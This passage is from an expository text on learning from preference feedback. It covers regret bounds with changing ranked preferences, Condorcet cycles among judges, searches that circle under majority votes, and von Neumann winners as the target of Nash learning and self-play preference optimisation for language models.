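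- Preferences are convex, so a blend of two settings that are at least as good as x is also at least as good as x. The person who likes iced tea and hot tea but not lukewarm tea breaks this rule.
- The regularity radius is positive everywhere except at the best setting, and near it shrinks no faster than in proportion to the gap.

The "function-free" theory is also less general than its name suggests. It removes the need to choose a function, but it still covers only preferences that some function can represent. If there is a single best setting, the level-set gap is itself a score that agrees with every answer. A straight line from the best setting to the nearest point on a worse setting's level set must first cross the level set of any better setting, so the better setting has the smaller gap.

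### When preferences change

In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the scores change from round to round. In each round, a program chooses among a fixed set of options, and the judge ranks some or all of them. Regret is the total value of the best single option in hindsight minus the total value of the program's choices. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero.

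This is impossible in general, even with two options. Suppose option b is always worth 0, and the judge ranks by the Bradley–Terry model, with differences in value divided by a temperature τ = 0.1. The table shows two worlds that produce the same rankings.

| | Value of option a | Average value | Judge ranks a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | −0.5 in 4 of 13 rounds, otherwise 0.15 | −0.05 | 57% |
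| World 2 | −0.02 in 58% of rounds, otherwise 0.1 | 0.03 | 57% |

A program should avoid a in world 1 and choose it in world 2, but it can't determine from the rankings which world it is in. If it chooses a with probability q, it loses 0.05q per round in world 1 and 0.03(1 − q) in world 2. With the best compromise, q = 3/8, it loses about 0.019 per round in either world, however long it runs. The difficulty, as with Zhang and Ying's risky policy, is that a ranking gives little extra weight to a rare large difference.

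The values in this example jump back and forth for ever. If they change slowly, the program can pool the rankings from recent rounds, estimate the gaps between the options' values from how often each option wins, and pass the estimates to a standard learning algorithm. Let P be the total change in the values over T rounds. The pooling adds regret of order P^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if the judge ranks every option, and P^(1/5)·T^(4/5) if the judge ranks only the options shown, up to logarithms. Average regret therefore approaches zero if P grows more slowly than T. But if P grows as √T, halving this part of the average regret takes 64 times as many rounds with full rankings and 1,024 times as many with partial ones.

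Like ZPG, the method requires a known link function, including the value of τ, and a judge who is sometimes inconsistent. The bound on the estimation error contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², which is about 14 for τ = 1 and about 49 million for τ = 0.1.

A judge with a memory may rank options by their average value so far. This average changes by at most 2/t in round t, so with full rankings and a fixed τ, regret can grow more slowly than T however much the values change. This is again impossible with a nearly exact judge, because as long as option a leads, the ranking is the same whether a is pulling further ahead or b is catching up. Liu and colleagues use this ambiguity to construct sequences on which any program loses at least about 0.024 per round over a million rounds.

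They also tested the method on choosing between four language models: Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. In each round the program sampled models to answer a prompt from a standard dataset, and a simulated user ranked the answers using average scores from a reward model. Average regret fell over time, so the program approached the performance of the best single model.

This is a mild test of changing preferences. The prompts came at random from one dataset, so the scores varied from prompt to prompt but their long-run averages were stable. The target was also the one model that did best overall, rather than the best model for each query. The method needs a lot of feedback. In further simulations with ten options, the program pooled at least 50,000 rankings for each estimate. At ten seconds per ranking, a user would need about 139 hours to provide 50,000.

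### How a majority can go round in circles

Three judges can each have perfectly consistent preferences and still disagree in a way that no score can represent.

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. By symmetry, a reward model fitted to these votes would give all three answers the same score and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although the preferred answer in each pair gets 67% of the votes.

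This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no such cycle. With three answers, a cycle appears in about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings. In a Luce model, each answer has a fixed weight that determines how often it comes first. If at least three judges draw their rankings independently from such a model, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

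That result overstates the problem for large populations. In the Luce model, answer i beats answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycles. For any fixed list of answers with different weights, a large enough panel would stop producing them too. Cycles that persist in a large panel require groups with different tastes, like the three judges in the table.

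Whether a cycle can occur also depends on how people answer. If every judge had the same linear link, majorities would follow the average scores, as in the risky-policy example, and no cycle could occur. The cycle is possible because exact answers don't show how much each judge cares.

### What a search does in a cycle

A program that moves whenever a majority prefers the new candidate to the current one can end up where it started. For example, it can go from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A.

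The search can also end up somewhere worse for everyone. Suppose three judges have their favourite settings at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each prefers whatever is closer to their own favourite. Their preferences are smooth and convex. The search starts at the centre, one unit from each corner. The table shows the distances to the three favourites after three votes, each won by two to one.

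| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Voted for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| After vote 1 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 and 3 |
| After vote 2 | 1.90 | 0.88 | 2.52 | 1 and 2 |
| After vote 3 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.38 | 1 and 3 |

All three judges now prefer the starting point. These candidates were large jumps chosen to produce this result. With small steps in random directions, a search near the centre that followed the votes would on average return to the centre.

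Small steps don't always help, though. Suppose the judge prefers x to y whenever y₁x₂ − y₂x₁ is positive, which means that x is less than half a turn anticlockwise from y around the origin. The direction that wins most clearly is always at right angles to the line from the origin to the current point. A search that starts one unit from the origin and takes steps of length 0.1 in that direction circles the origin and drifts outwards, reaching a distance of two units after 300 steps. Each point beats the one before, but the search never settles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) uses a game on a disc to show that when a program trains against its own latest version, beating that version doesn't imply beating the earlier ones.

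### A mixture that no rival beats

If no single output beats all the others, a random mixture can still hold its own against each of them. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call such a mixture a von Neumann winner. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a beats b minus the probability that b beats a. A mixture that chooses output a with probability w(a) is a von Neumann winner if

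Σ w(a)·P(a, b) ≥ 0 for every output b.

For the three judges, the solution is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Against A, this mixture draws when it chooses A, is more likely to lose than win when it chooses B, and is as likely to win with C as it is to lose with B. Counting a draw as half a win, it therefore wins half the time, and the same holds against B and C.

When three outputs form a cycle and the margins differ, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a formula in which each output's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two.

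| Contest | Win rate | Margin | Output not involved | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 0.2 | C | 14% |
| B beats C | 70% | 0.4 | A | 29% |
| C beats A | 90% | 0.8 | B | 57% |

C has the smallest weight even though it has the biggest win. A beats B, which makes up a large share of the mixture, but C beats A so heavily that a small share of C is enough to stop A from beating the mixture overall.

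A von Neumann winner always exists. One can treat the comparison as a game in which two players each choose an output and the judge picks the winner. Because the rules favour neither player, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixture of outputs that does at least as well as any opponent on average. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that social choice theorists had studied the same idea since the 1960s under the name maximal lotteries.

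If one output beats every other by majority, it is the only von Neumann winner, even if the outputs below it form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the von Neumann winner must be a mixture of outputs exactly when no single output beats all the others. In their ranking model with three judges, the chance that such an output exists falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of outputs.

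The guarantee covers only average win rates, so someone who receives B from the mixture may still have preferred A. A person who wants one finished picture has little use for a random choice among three. A mixture makes more sense for a language model that answers the same question for many people, because its answers will sometimes suit one taste and sometimes another.

Dudík and colleagues find the mixture by letting two copies of a learning algorithm compete. Each copy is rewarded for beating the other, and their average choices approach a von Neumann winner. Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models. It trains a network to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without giving either answer a score, and then trains two policies to win against each other. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) also aims for the von Neumann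 winner by having a model play against itself.
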